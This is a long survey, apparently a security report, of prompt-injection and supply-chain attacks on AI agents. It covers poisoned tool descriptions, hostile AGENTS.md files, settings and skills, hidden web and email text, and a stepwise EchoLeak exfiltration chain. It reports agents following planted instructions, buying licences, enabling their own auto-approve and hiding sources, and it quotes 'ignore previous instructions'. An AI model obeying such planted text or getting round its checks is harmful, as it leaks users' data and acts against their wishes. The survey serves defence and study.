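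| The agent makes the requested call with an altered parameter | The user asks to send an email, and the agent changes the recipient | 46.7% |

Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5 percent. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8 percent, and Qwen3-14B with reasoning turned off had the lowest, at 5.1 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3 percent of cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training rarely helped because the harmful step was an ordinary use of a trusted tool.

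Most attack failures happened because the model ignored the planted instruction, but in 18.9 percent of them the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these calls as failures because they were less stealthy, but an owner would still want to prevent them.

They also conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. The evidence for an effect of reasoning is fairly strong within the Qwen3 family, where turning it on raised the attack success rate for all four sizes, from 14.0 to 41.8 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model. The evidence on size is weaker because, with reasoning on, the 14-billion model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion model less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

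#### Why ordinary injection text fails here

Wang and colleagues also took attack text from InjecAgent, a benchmark for instructions planted in tool results, and put it in tool descriptions. The attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B 0.1 percent of the time with reasoning and 0 percent of the time without it.

One proposed reason is that a tool result is the latest thing the model has read, so an instruction in it stands out, whereas a description is one entry in a long list that was there from the start. The other is that the InjecAgent text contained only an action, while an effective description also says when to act and gives a plausible reason, such as a security check before any file operation.

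The explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues tested it on only one model. The result still matters to anyone who tests an agent's defences, because an agent that withstands attacks written for tool results could follow a tool description written to attack it.

#### Newer models and different clients

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested somewhat newer models on WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. The study measured how often models called a malicious tool, comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

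Five of the eight attacks depended on how the attacker worded the tool's description. Their average success rate was about 39 percent on the two older models and 30 percent on the three newer ones. Success varied much more between individual models than between these two groups. One attack succeeded in 72 percent of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 35 percent on GPT-5.4 and none on Claude Opus 4.6. Another succeeded in 50 percent of attempts on Opus. Two attacks that only needed the malicious tool to be present still averaged 94 and 100 percent success on the newer models.

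These models have since been replaced, and MCPTox measured the misuse of legitimate tools, which is different from calling a malicious one. Several more recent models followed none of the planted instructions in the replay of hidden GitHub comments, but that doesn't show they would ignore a poisoned tool description. The comments arrived as issue text, while a tool description is where a model normally gets information about how a tool works.

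Whether a poisoned tool description works can depend as much on the client's system prompt as on the model. Zhao and colleagues tested one such description 15 times on each of ten combinations of client and model, and it succeeded in 89.3 percent of attempts. GPT-4o followed it every time in a simple client called fast-agent and never in Cursor. When the researchers gave fast-agent Cursor's system prompt, GPT-4o followed the description in only one of 15 attempts.

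However, Cursor's prompt did not protect other models. In Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 followed the description every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 93.3 percent of attempts. An owner who changes only an agent's model therefore needs to test the agent again.

### Hardening the legitimate servers

When an attack misuses a legitimate tool, that tool's server may be able to stop it. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) compared ordinary servers with hardened versions in three workflows for email, documents and cryptocurrency.

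The first tests covered four OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. An attack counted as successful only if the recorded MCP messages linked the planted content to a data leak or an unauthorised action. Poisoned descriptions or schemas succeeded in 22.6 percent of 860 completed runs. Malicious servers and instructions hidden in images succeeded more often, at 34.5 and 38.7 percent respectively. The models, tasks and definition of success all differ from those in MCPTox, so the lower figure for descriptions is not evidence of progress since then.

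For the hardened servers, Hao and Tan removed instructions about policy from the descriptions. They also added lists of allowed destinations, checks on sensitive parameters and logs of each call's arguments. This took 27 lines of code per server on average and cleared all 29 faults that their code analyser had found. The effect on attacks was less consistent:

| Workflow | Attack success, original server | Attack success, hardened server |
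|---|---|---|
| Email | 33.3% | 0% |
| Cryptocurrency | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Documents | 8.3% | 25.0% |

Each comparison used only 36 runs, so the worse result for documents represents at most six more successful attacks and could be chance. The figures also do not isolate the effect of poisoned descriptions. In a smaller test that did, the attack failed in all five runs against the original server, so hardening could not have lowered the success rate.

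In the same test, Hao and Tan put a false destination in an image. With the original server, the agent sent a message there in all five runs. With the hardened server, which checks the destination, the agent still sent a message each time, but never to the attacker's destination. The check works just as well when the false destination comes from another server's tool description, because it examines the destination rather than the text that influenced the model. It can't stop an attack whose goal is an action the server allows.

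### Pinning, signing and scanning

#### Pinning a description

To pin a tool, the client computes a hash of its definition when the user approves it. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the definition changes. The client computes the hash again each time the server returns its list of tools, and if the hash has changed, it blocks the tool until someone approves the new version. *mcpseal*, a free command-line program, stores the hashes in a file and enforces them with a proxy between the client and its servers.

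The protection pinning gives depends on what goes into the hash. In jkelly-dev1's *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project built on the current MCP revision, pinning a hash of only what the approval dialog had shown caught one of eight changes.

The program *mcpseal* hashes a tool's name, description and input schema, but not its annotations. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) post, clients mostly use annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation. For example, a client might run a tool without asking if a trusted server marks it as read-only. If an attacker took over that server and marked a tool that deletes files as read-only, a hash without annotations would not change. Hashing the whole definition is safest.

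When a hash changes, the user needs to see the old and new text side by side. If the screen shows only that a tool has changed, people may click "approve" without reading the description, especially if honest developers update their descriptions often. Rashidi recommends that the approval screen also show a placeholder for any character it cannot display, or reject the text.

Pinning stops a description from changing unnoticed, but it doesn't protect against a description that was malicious when the user approved it. It also can't detect a change in the tool's behaviour if the description stays the same, because the pinned definition doesn't include the server's code.

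#### Digests and signatures

The proposal SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a hash for every tool. It was not in the specification as of 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), and the July revision's list of changes does not include it. Published hashes would make versions easier to compare, but a malicious server could publish a new hash with its new text, so the client would still have to store the old hash to detect the change.

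Signatures would show who issued a tool definition and whether anyone had altered it since. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026; draft revised August 2026) proposes a cryptographic layer for MCP that includes protection for tool definitions. This would help against an impostor or an intruder without the developer's signing key, but not against a developer who turns malicious, since that developer can sign the poisoned version too.

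Another approach is to replace the developer's text. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes TRUSTDESC, a system that generates a tool's description from its code. This could remove a planted instruction even at first approval, but it requires the code, which the operator of a remote server may not provide.

#### Scanners

A scanner searches tool descriptions for signs of an attack before the agent uses them. Zhao and colleagues tested two scanners, Invariant Labs' mcp-scan and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, on 120 malicious servers. Ten of the servers had poisoned tool descriptions or other poisoned tool metadata, and each scanner caught four of those ten.

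mcp-scan had to start a server to read its descriptions, so any malicious startup code ran before the scan finished. AI-Infra-Guard used a language model to inspect both code and descriptions, which took about ten minutes and $0.50 per server. A clean scan from either tool was poor evidence that a description was safe, though this finding comes from 2025 versions and a small sample of ten servers.

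Honest descriptions also contain instructions, which is part of why malicious ones are hard to detect. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified six suspicious descriptions in the registry mcp.so. One included an instruction that, after finishing its current task, the model should call a tool that marks an email as handled. That could be an attempt to control the agent or a developer's clumsy way of documenting a routine. Hao and Tan treat such wording as a fault even when the developer means no harm, since a description is a poor place for an important rule.

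Counts of poisoned tools vary. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 open-source servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5 percent, or roughly 100 servers. A suspicious description does not prove an attack, so these counts do not show how many people have used tool poisoning to do harm.

#### Fewer servers

Trail of Bits advises users to disable servers they don't need. This removes both possible sources of poisoned text and tools that the text could lead the agent to misuse. Going from five connected servers to two cuts the number of ordered pairs in which one server's descriptions could interfere with another's tools from 20 (5 × 4) to 2.

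The choice of servers matters as well as the number. The Model Context Protocol project notes that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session, and that most clients treat installing a server as sufficient reason to trust it. A weather server of unknown origin can do little harm in a session with no other tools and no private data. In a session with email and a shell, its description could influence how the agent uses both. An owner who needs all three can run the weather server in a separate session, so that its description never shares a context window with the email and shell tools.

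## Instruction files, settings and skills

A coding agent also takes text from the project it is working on. When it opens a project, its harness automatically loads files with certain names. Some contain instructions, which the harness passes to the model. Others contain settings, which the harness applies directly without the model evaluating them.

### What loads when a project opens

Instruction files explain how to work on a project, for example which tests to run before proposing a change. Codex reads AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, according to Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks*. Cursor has "rules" files for the same purpose. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) points out that Codex loads AGENTS.md before it starts work, keeps it for the whole session and treats it as trusted.

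| File | What acts on it | What a hostile version could do |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, editor rules | The model | Ask for unsafe code or a harmful command |
| Settings, such as `.claude/settings.json` | The harness | Turn off approval prompts |
| Environment files, such as `.gemini/.env` | The harness | Alter a command that the harness runs |
| Git configuration and hooks | Git, when the agent uses it | Run a program the attacker chose |

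A model may refuse an instruction that looks wrong, but ordinary software applies the settings in the last three rows without judging them. Training a model to resist prompt injection therefore does nothing about those rows. For the Git row, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws in September that let a repository's Git configuration run commands through seven coding agents. Four were still unpatched.

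Attackers can also combine the two kinds of file. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack on versions of Cursor before 2.5 that used a hook, a script Git runs automatically at certain events. Git does not copy a repository's hooks when someone clones it, so the attacker stored a second repository, with its own hook, among the project's ordinary files. The user cloned the project and asked the agent to explain the code. AGENTS.md contained instructions to enter the second repository and switch to its main branch with a routine Git command. When the agent ran the command, Git ran the hook. The model had no information about the hook when it chose the command.

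A model can also influence its harness's settings, and an agent that can edit them can remove its own restrictions. clawdbytes (2026) describes a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, in which hidden instructions in a pull request's description led the agent to turn on its own auto-approve mode.

### Who can change these files

As with issue templates, a stranger needs a maintainer's approval to change these files on the default branch, but an attacker with a maintainer's password or access token can change them without it. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) describes two campaigns, Gheist and Testmetest, that used stolen developer credentials to compromise workflows and steal secrets. Smith counts the configuration of AI coding assistants among the blind spots the campaigns exposed.

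A contributor can also change these files in an unmerged branch, which affects an agent if it works inside that branch. This happens when a workflow downloads a pull request's version of the project to review it. Vaughan (2026) describes how a contributor could exploit this in Codex by adding a file called AGENTS.override.md, which replaces the project's AGENTS.md entirely. The context window would then lack any security rules the maintainers had written in AGENTS.md. The new file would appear in the pull request's list of changes, but an automated review can start before a person reads that list.

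People already attack workflows that trust unmerged branches, without using an agent. StepSecurity examined two pull requests containing a backdoor, submitted to one of GitHub's most popular repositories. The project's quality check compiled and ran the code with the repository's permissions, giving it access to a token that could push commits and merge pull requests.

A dependency, an outside package that the project uses, can also write instruction files. Vaughan cites research that NVIDIA's AI Red Team published on 20 April 2026, in which a compromised dependency wrote a malicious AGENTS.md. Such a package is already running code on the machine, but the file also lets the attacker influence the code that the agent writes. If a maintainer merges that code, it can remain in the project after the package is removed.

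Automatic loading makes all these routes more effective. Research summarised by Vaughan (2026) found that attacks succeed more often through files the harness always loads than through files it loads only under certain conditions.

### The rules-file attack of 2025

In March 2025, the security company Pillar Security published an attack it called the "Rules File Backdoor". The researchers used characters that editors do not display to hide instructions in a rules file for Cursor and GitHub Copilot. A developer who opened the file saw ordinary coding guidance, while the model also received instructions to add a malicious script to the web pages it wrote and not to mention it. Both vendors replied that users are responsible for reviewing the code an assistant suggests.

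Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, had a related problem when it came out that June. ITPro's *A flaw in Google’s new Gemini CLI tool* reports that the security firm Tracebit took two days to find that the agent, with default settings, could silently run malicious commands when used on untrusted code.

### Workspace trust

Coding agents now commonly show a prompt the first time a person opens a project folder, asking whether they trust it. The harness should ignore the folder's settings until the person agrees.

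Claude Code used to read a project's permission settings before showing the trust prompt, according to clawdbytes. A hostile project's settings could therefore turn on the mode that skips permission checks, and the user would never see the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-33068, in version 2.1.53.

A developer's decision to trust a folder can also go out of date. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* found that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all remember trust by folder. If a later commit changes the project's configuration, the harness may load the new version without asking again, and a developer who only downloads the latest changes can end up running an attacker's command.

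According to Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, all three vendors closed the report without a fix. Anthropic marked it "Informative", OpenAI gave it its lowest priority, P5, and Google chose "Won't Fix". Their argument is reasonable, since a person who trusts a project will probably run its code anyway, so a malicious commit could attack them that way. But a developer who only wants an agent to summarise the latest changes has not decided to run anything. Mindgard proposes tying trust to the content of the configuration and asking again when an executable part changes, much as pinning does for tool descriptions. The extra prompts seem a small burden, because projects change these settings far less often than their code.

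### Automated jobs and the Gemini CLI flaw

When Gemini CLI runs in a workflow in headless mode, nobody is present to answer a trust prompt, so until April 2026 it trusted the folder automatically in that mode. Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), explains that this was dangerous in workflows that review pull requests from strangers.

The CVE record, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), locates the fault in the code that launches the agent's container, the sealed-off environment in which its commands are supposed to run. With the advisory, it gives the following path:

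1. An outsider opens a pull request that includes a crafted `.gemini/.env` file.
2. The project's workflow downloads the branch and starts Gemini CLI in headless mode.
3. Gemini CLI trusts the folder and loads the file's environment variables, which are named values that programs use as settings.
4. The launcher uses the attacker's text in a system command without making it safe first.
5. The attacker's command runs on the host machine before the sandbox exists.

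The model takes no part in any of these steps, so this is not prompt injection. A model that never followed planted instructions would have been just as exposed.

Both documents list a severity score of 10.0 out of 10 for the flaw, CVE-2026-12537, though INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), a Spanish government record, also lists a score of 7.8. A US government assessment attached to the CVE record in June 2026 listed no known exploitation.

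Google's fix, in version 0.39.1, makes Gemini CLI ignore a folder's configuration in headless mode until someone has explicitly trusted the folder, as it already did in interactive use. A workflow's owner grants this trust in advance by setting a variable. Google tells owners to set it if only trusted collaborators can supply the input, and to harden the workflow before setting it if strangers can, because the variable offers no protection by itself. Workflows that relied on the old behaviour stopped loading their settings after the update, and an owner who sets the variable just to get them working again also brings back the risk.

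An automated job would be safer if it took its instruction files and settings only from the default branch and treated the branch under review purely as material to read. It would then follow rules that a maintainer had accepted, and would examine a contributor's AGENTS.md like any other changed file.

### The Black Hat findings

Elad Meged of Novee Security, one of the people who reported the Gemini flaw, presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent on its vendor's own repository with default settings, so no vendor could blame a user's configuration. In each product, one component marked something as safe, and a later component with more power relied on that mark.

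#### Gemini CLI

Meged's talk also covered an attack on Gemini CLI that did involve the model. Owners could give the agent a list of permitted shell commands, but in its auto-approve mode Gemini CLI ignored the details of the list. Allowing one harmless command in effect allowed all of them, and a stranger could write an issue asking the agent to run any command. Those commands could also read secrets from the parent process, the same gap that "Comment and Control" exploited in Copilot.

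#### Codex

The Codex attack shows how a hijack can outlast the run in which it began. OpenAI's workflow ran the agent twice in the same folder, with more privileges the second time. An attacker's text could lead the first pass to write malicious instructions into AGENTS.md. The second pass then loaded the file as trusted guidance, although no maintainer had written or accepted it. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs and now documents AGENTS.md as an untrusted input (Underhill, 2026, *Black Hat 2026*). Other organisations that run several passes in one folder may still be exposed.

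#### Claude Code

Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action, the second and third each after Anthropic had patched the previous one. The first let a Git command past 23 checks on shell commands, because the checks treated part of the command as harmless text, while Git treated that part as the path of a program to run. After Anthropic removed shell access, Meged extracted secrets through file-reading commands that needed no approval.

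The last flaw, CVE-2026-54316, came from a default inside the harness rather than a project file. Anthropic had approved all of huggingface.co, a site where anyone can publish AI models, for Claude Code's web-fetching tool. According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the agent could therefore request any address on the site without a permission prompt, even if the owner had restricted its tools. An attacker who had already planted text in the context window could make the agent leak data by requesting the attacker's own pages on the site. The flaw has a severity score of 6.0 in the record, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163.

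#### Whether these were flaws

*클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* (송, 2026) reports that Anthropic defended some of Claude Code's remote-execution behaviour as working "as designed". That defence does not cover the Hugging Face problem, for which Anthropic published an advisory. Google gave its flaw the highest possible severity score and changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust. OpenAI treated the Codex problem largely as a matter of how a workflow is set up.

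Google treated the headless flaw and Mindgard's report differently, although in both a project's configuration can run code. In Mindgard's case a person had once agreed to trust the folder, while in the headless case nobody had. That lack of consent supports treating the headless flaw as more serious, but a person's earlier consent is a poor reason to let one approval cover every future version of a file.

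### Skills

A skill is a package of instructions for a particular task, which a user can install from a public registry. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a skill as usually a file called SKILL.md, sometimes with Python or JavaScript programs alongside it. The harness typically shows the model each skill's name and short description. If the model decides that a skill fits the task, it reads the full instructions and may run any included programs.

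An attacker can use each part of a skill differently. The description can make the model choose the skill more often, much as a poisoned tool description can. The instructions can redirect the agent, and the programs can do harm directly with whatever access the user has given the agent. According to *MalSkillBench*, researchers have mostly studied the instructions and paid less attention to the programs.

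Two large collections give a rough idea of how common malicious skills are:

| Collection | Skills | Malicious skills found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousAgentSkillsBench | 98,380 | 157 | About 1 in 630 |
| Wild-Skills-150K | About 150,000 | 400 | About 1 in 375 |

The first row comes from *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark that combines public datasets, and the second from *MalSkills* (2026), which tested an automated detector. The collections may overlap, so adding the counts could include some skills twice. In *MalSkills*, reviewers checked only the 620 skills that the detector flagged, so the true number of malicious skills could be higher. Neither count measures how many people installed a malicious skill.

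Scanning a registry is hard because malicious skills are so rare that even a low error rate produces many false alerts. Reviewers rejected 220 of the detector's 620 flags, more than a third. If the collection held 150,000 skills, the detector wrongly flagged only about one harmless skill in 700. Some skills are also hard to classify by hand, since a tool for security testing can look like an attack. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills from public registries, made no public accusations in such cases and left the decision to the skill's maintainers. Other cases were clearer, such as a skill that secretly added blind-copy recipients to emails.

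That study found that registries did not review what a skill's instructions meant. Some run security checks, but *MalSkills* found 262 of its 400 malicious skills in three registries that advertise such checks (ClawHub, Skills.sh and Skills Directory). A listing there therefore doesn't guarantee that a skill is safe, though the checks may still be useful, because nobody knows how many malicious skills they had already kept out.

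A user can also sort skills and instruction files by author. *Supply Chain Attacks on AI Agents*, by timetobuildbob, describes an agent that loads about 304 files, including 34 third-party skills. Its scanner searches for 20 suspicious patterns at each commit, which takes about half a second. It misses cleverly reworded instructions and files that change after the commit but before the agent loads them. Pinning third-party skills would close the second gap, as it does for tool descriptions.

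## Web pages, emails and retrieved documents

A harness loads instruction files by name, but web pages, emails and shared documents enter the context window when a search selects them while the agent is working. The owner therefore usually can't tell in advance which ones the agent will read. An attacker who wants the agent to read their text has to influence the search or write to a place the agent already searches.

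### From the source to the context window

A document goes through five steps on its way to the model:

| Step | What happens | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A search engine or retrieval system picks documents that match a query | Anyone who can publish a page, send an email or write to a shared folder |
| Download | A tool requests the document | The server's operator and whoever wrote the link |
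| Extraction | Software turns the file into text | The document's author and the maker of the extraction tool |
| Truncation | Software cuts text that is too long | The author, through the document's length and order |
| Insertion | The harness adds the text to the context as a tool result | The makers of the harness |

On the open web, which pages an agent retrieves depends on how they rank in search results. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that posed as documentation for a Python library called requests-secure-v2. The attacker filled the page's code with phrases that developers search for when they install a package or troubleshoot an error. A coding agent looking for help with the library could find this page near the top of its results. The attacker also had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites.

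Some coding agents get documentation from a service that collects it from many projects. The service passes on whatever its sources contain, so anyone who can change a library's documentation at the source can reach every agent that asks the service about that library. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda has described poisoned documentation that could lead a coding assistant to add a credential-leaking line to a program's login code.

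Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history. An attacker can add text to some of these sources without ranking high in public search results. Anyone who knows the user's address can send email to the mailbox, and a supplier's staff can write to a folder the company shares with them.

Retrieval systems often compare texts by meaning. They split documents into passages, convert each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's question. A long malicious email that covers many subjects can match a wider range of questions than a short one, which would match only a few.

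A server can send one page to AI agents and another to people. A person who opens the same address to check it may therefore see something harmless. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) acknowledge that their survey of the web, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, would have missed such pages.

The author of a link can also plant text without controlling the site. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, mentions attacks that add instructions after the "#" in a legitimate web address. Browsers do not send that part to the server, so the site's owner cannot notice it.

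If a tool truncates a long page and keeps only the beginning, an instruction near the top is kept, but a later passage that contradicts it may be cut. Khodayari and colleagues found about 53 percent of the injections they collected in response headers (technical information sent ahead of a page) or in the early parts of the page's code. Attackers can also exploit length itself. In April 2026 Google described a site that tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading, apparently to waste their resources.

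After insertion, some harnesses also save a copy of the page for later runs.

### Why extraction keeps hidden text

A web page's file contains text and rules for displaying it. The rules can make text transparent, shrink it to nothing, give it the same color as the background or move it off the screen. A browser applies these rules, but a simple text extractor ignores them and collects the words in order. Its output includes any hidden text alongside the visible text, with nothing to tell them apart.

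PDFs can also hide text. A PDF contains commands to draw characters at certain positions, sizes and colours. White characters on a white page are invisible to a reader, but software that extracts the text collects them like any others. Unit 42 notes that job applicants have hidden text in their résumés asking to be hired, and that researchers have reportedly hidden requests for positive reviews in academic papers.

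Khodayari and colleagues tested how the form of a page affects a model. They took 100 pages with different injections and asked 13 models to summarise each one in four forms, making 5,200 runs in total. The models only wrote summaries and had no tools to misuse.

| Form of the page | Model followed the injection | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, with its tags and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
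| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |

Khodayari and colleagues think the other forms gave models clues that the text was hidden, and that plain text removes those clues. They warn that a low rate isn't always a sign of resistance, because many of the errors happened when long pages exceeded a model's context window. But errors can't explain most of the difference, since the rate without the failed runs is still only about 1.4 percent for HTML and 0.3 percent for full responses.

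Small models were the most vulnerable, following 8 percent of plain-text injections. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. A warning in an agent's answer therefore doesn't prove that the attack failed.

An extraction tool could apply a page's display rules and drop any text a person would not see. This needs care because legitimate pages also hide text, for example in collapsed menus and in descriptions for blind readers. This filtering also would not remove visible planted text.

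### Actions, arguments and facts

Planted text can change an agent's control flow (which actions it takes and in what order) and its data flow (the values that go into those actions). It can also give the agent false information that leads it to a wrong conclusion.

Zscaler tested the first effect with the fake documentation page. Hidden text on the page presented buying a $3 licence as the way to fix an error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four models bought the licence, although the user only needed help with code: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

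Barracuda described an invoice email that illustrates the second effect. A hidden block instructed the AI summarising the email to add a fake priority task that changed a vendor's payment details. An employee who believed the summary would send the attacker money that the company owed the vendor. If an agent made the payment itself, it would be using the right tool for the right purpose, so limiting which tools it can use would not help.

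False information can produce the third effect without any instruction. A page can falsely state that a library requires a paid licence, or an invoice can list the wrong bank account, and an agent that accepts the information as true will act on it. The fake documentation page contained such a statement in its metadata, next to the hidden instructions, so Zscaler's test can't show which of the two influenced the four models.

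A filter that searches for instructions will miss a false statement that doesn't contain any. For example, a wrong account number looks just like a right one, and training the filter on examples of commands won't help it tell them apart. The filter will also raise false alarms, because legitimate documentation, like tool descriptions, contains instructions.

A second source that the attacker doesn't control helps protect an agent. Zscaler's other test used a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site's metadata falsely named the real debank.com as its publisher, and hidden text described the fake address as authoritative. When the agent also had the content of the official site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without that content, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when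 it was the only source.

Even true or meaningless text can affect an automated decision. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails that contained large amounts of hidden, harmless text. This text targeted email filters, including AI-based ones, rather than agents. It makes a malicious message look more like a normal one without giving the filter any instructions.

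### A survey of the open web

In a survey first published in April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions". The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate sites). The researchers then checked the matches, partly in groups, to remove tutorials and news articles that only discussed prompt injection.

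Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. They appeared on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Site operators had placed 81 percent of the injections. People who posted content such as job advertisements had added 18 percent, and visitors had added 2 percent in comments.

The researchers added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. These give a more complete picture of people's aims but can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers searched there only for pages that contained them. The table covers all 15,387 injections, some of which had more than one aim.

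| Aim | Injections | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, for example by making it return random numbers | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, site or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

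Most of this text seems to come from site owners who object to AI systems collecting their pages. As in the GitHub census, deliberate theft was rare. 54 templates account for 95 percent of the injections. The injections are also long-lived, as about 66 percent of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier already contained an injection at that time.

About 70 percent of the injections were in places that browsers do not display, such as headers, comments and metadata. About half of all the injections were in response headers. An agent that receives only a page's extracted text never sees those headers, so the survey overstates how often such an agent would encounter an injection.

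In other ways the survey understates the problem. It searched for known phrases, mostly in English, and could not cover social media or pages behind a login. It would also have missed any page that misled agents with false information alone. As with the GitHub census, a low average rate is a poor measure of the risk to an agent that attackers have targeted.

Google scanned several editions of the same archive using phrase matching, its Gemini model and then human reviewers. It found pranks, attempts at promotion, requests that AI systems stay away, and a small number of malicious attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the malicious attempts looked like experiments by individual site owners. They increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the absolute increase could be small.

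### Campaigns in 2026

Unit 42 found a more purposeful attack in a scam advertisement for "military glasses", whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The attacker hid the same message in different ways so that at least one copy might get past a filter. Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and called it the first known attempt of its kind. It knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker.

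Other pages in Unit 42's report were designed to make agents buy a subscription or delete a database. One promoted a fake betting site in plain, visible text in its footer, where few people would read it.

The fake documentation site reported by Zscaler was also meant to cheat human developers, and its visible page showed the same payment options. The site's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site asked for, so they may have come from earlier scams and are not evidence that any agent paid.

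Attackers have added hidden instructions for AI assistants to ordinary fraud emails. On 7 October 2026, Barracuda reported a campaign that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Each email carried a password-protected attachment that led to stolen credentials or malware. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden text could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent. According to Mascellino, Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

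*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes another campaign, which the email security company Sublime Security saw on 22 October. The emails impersonated a cybersecurity company and went mostly to financial controllers, with invoices for about $88,000. They included fake earlier replies from the target's own executives and offered a discount that was about to expire. The instructions for email agents were invisible to the person reading.

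These reports show that criminals consider hidden instructions worth trying, but not that any company lost money because an agent obeyed them. Adding the text takes almost no effort, and the rest of the email works on people, so attackers would have little reason to stop even if the hidden instructions never worked.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is the best-documented case of an email attack on a company's AI assistant. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, discovered it in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account.

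The attacker needed no account at the target company, only an employee's email address. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker sent the employee an email with no attachment or malware. The employee did not have to open it.
2. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection checked the email. The attacker had written the instructions as if they were for the employee and never mentioned AI or Copilot, so the classifier let them through.
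3. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. The email was long and repeated its instructions under headings such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, which made it likely that Copilot would retrieve some part of it.
4. The context window now held the attacker's text along with internal documents and the conversation so far. Copilot followed the instructions to pick out the most sensitive information and put it into the web address of an image in its answer.
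5. Copilot's output filter normally removed links to outside sites, but it didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
6. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. A security policy allowed images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request. The service contacted the attacker's server and delivered the data as part of the address.

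The email also included an instruction never to refer to it, for "compliance reasons", so Copilot did not list it as a source. The employee would have seen only Copilot's answer, possibly with a broken image.

Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history and any files or messages it had retrieved. Security researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything, but the employee did have to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) lists occasional use of Copilot among the attack's conditions.

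An earlier attack on the same product required the user to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a phishing email, reported to Microsoft in February 2024, that made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and within six months Aim Labs had found an attack that needed no click.

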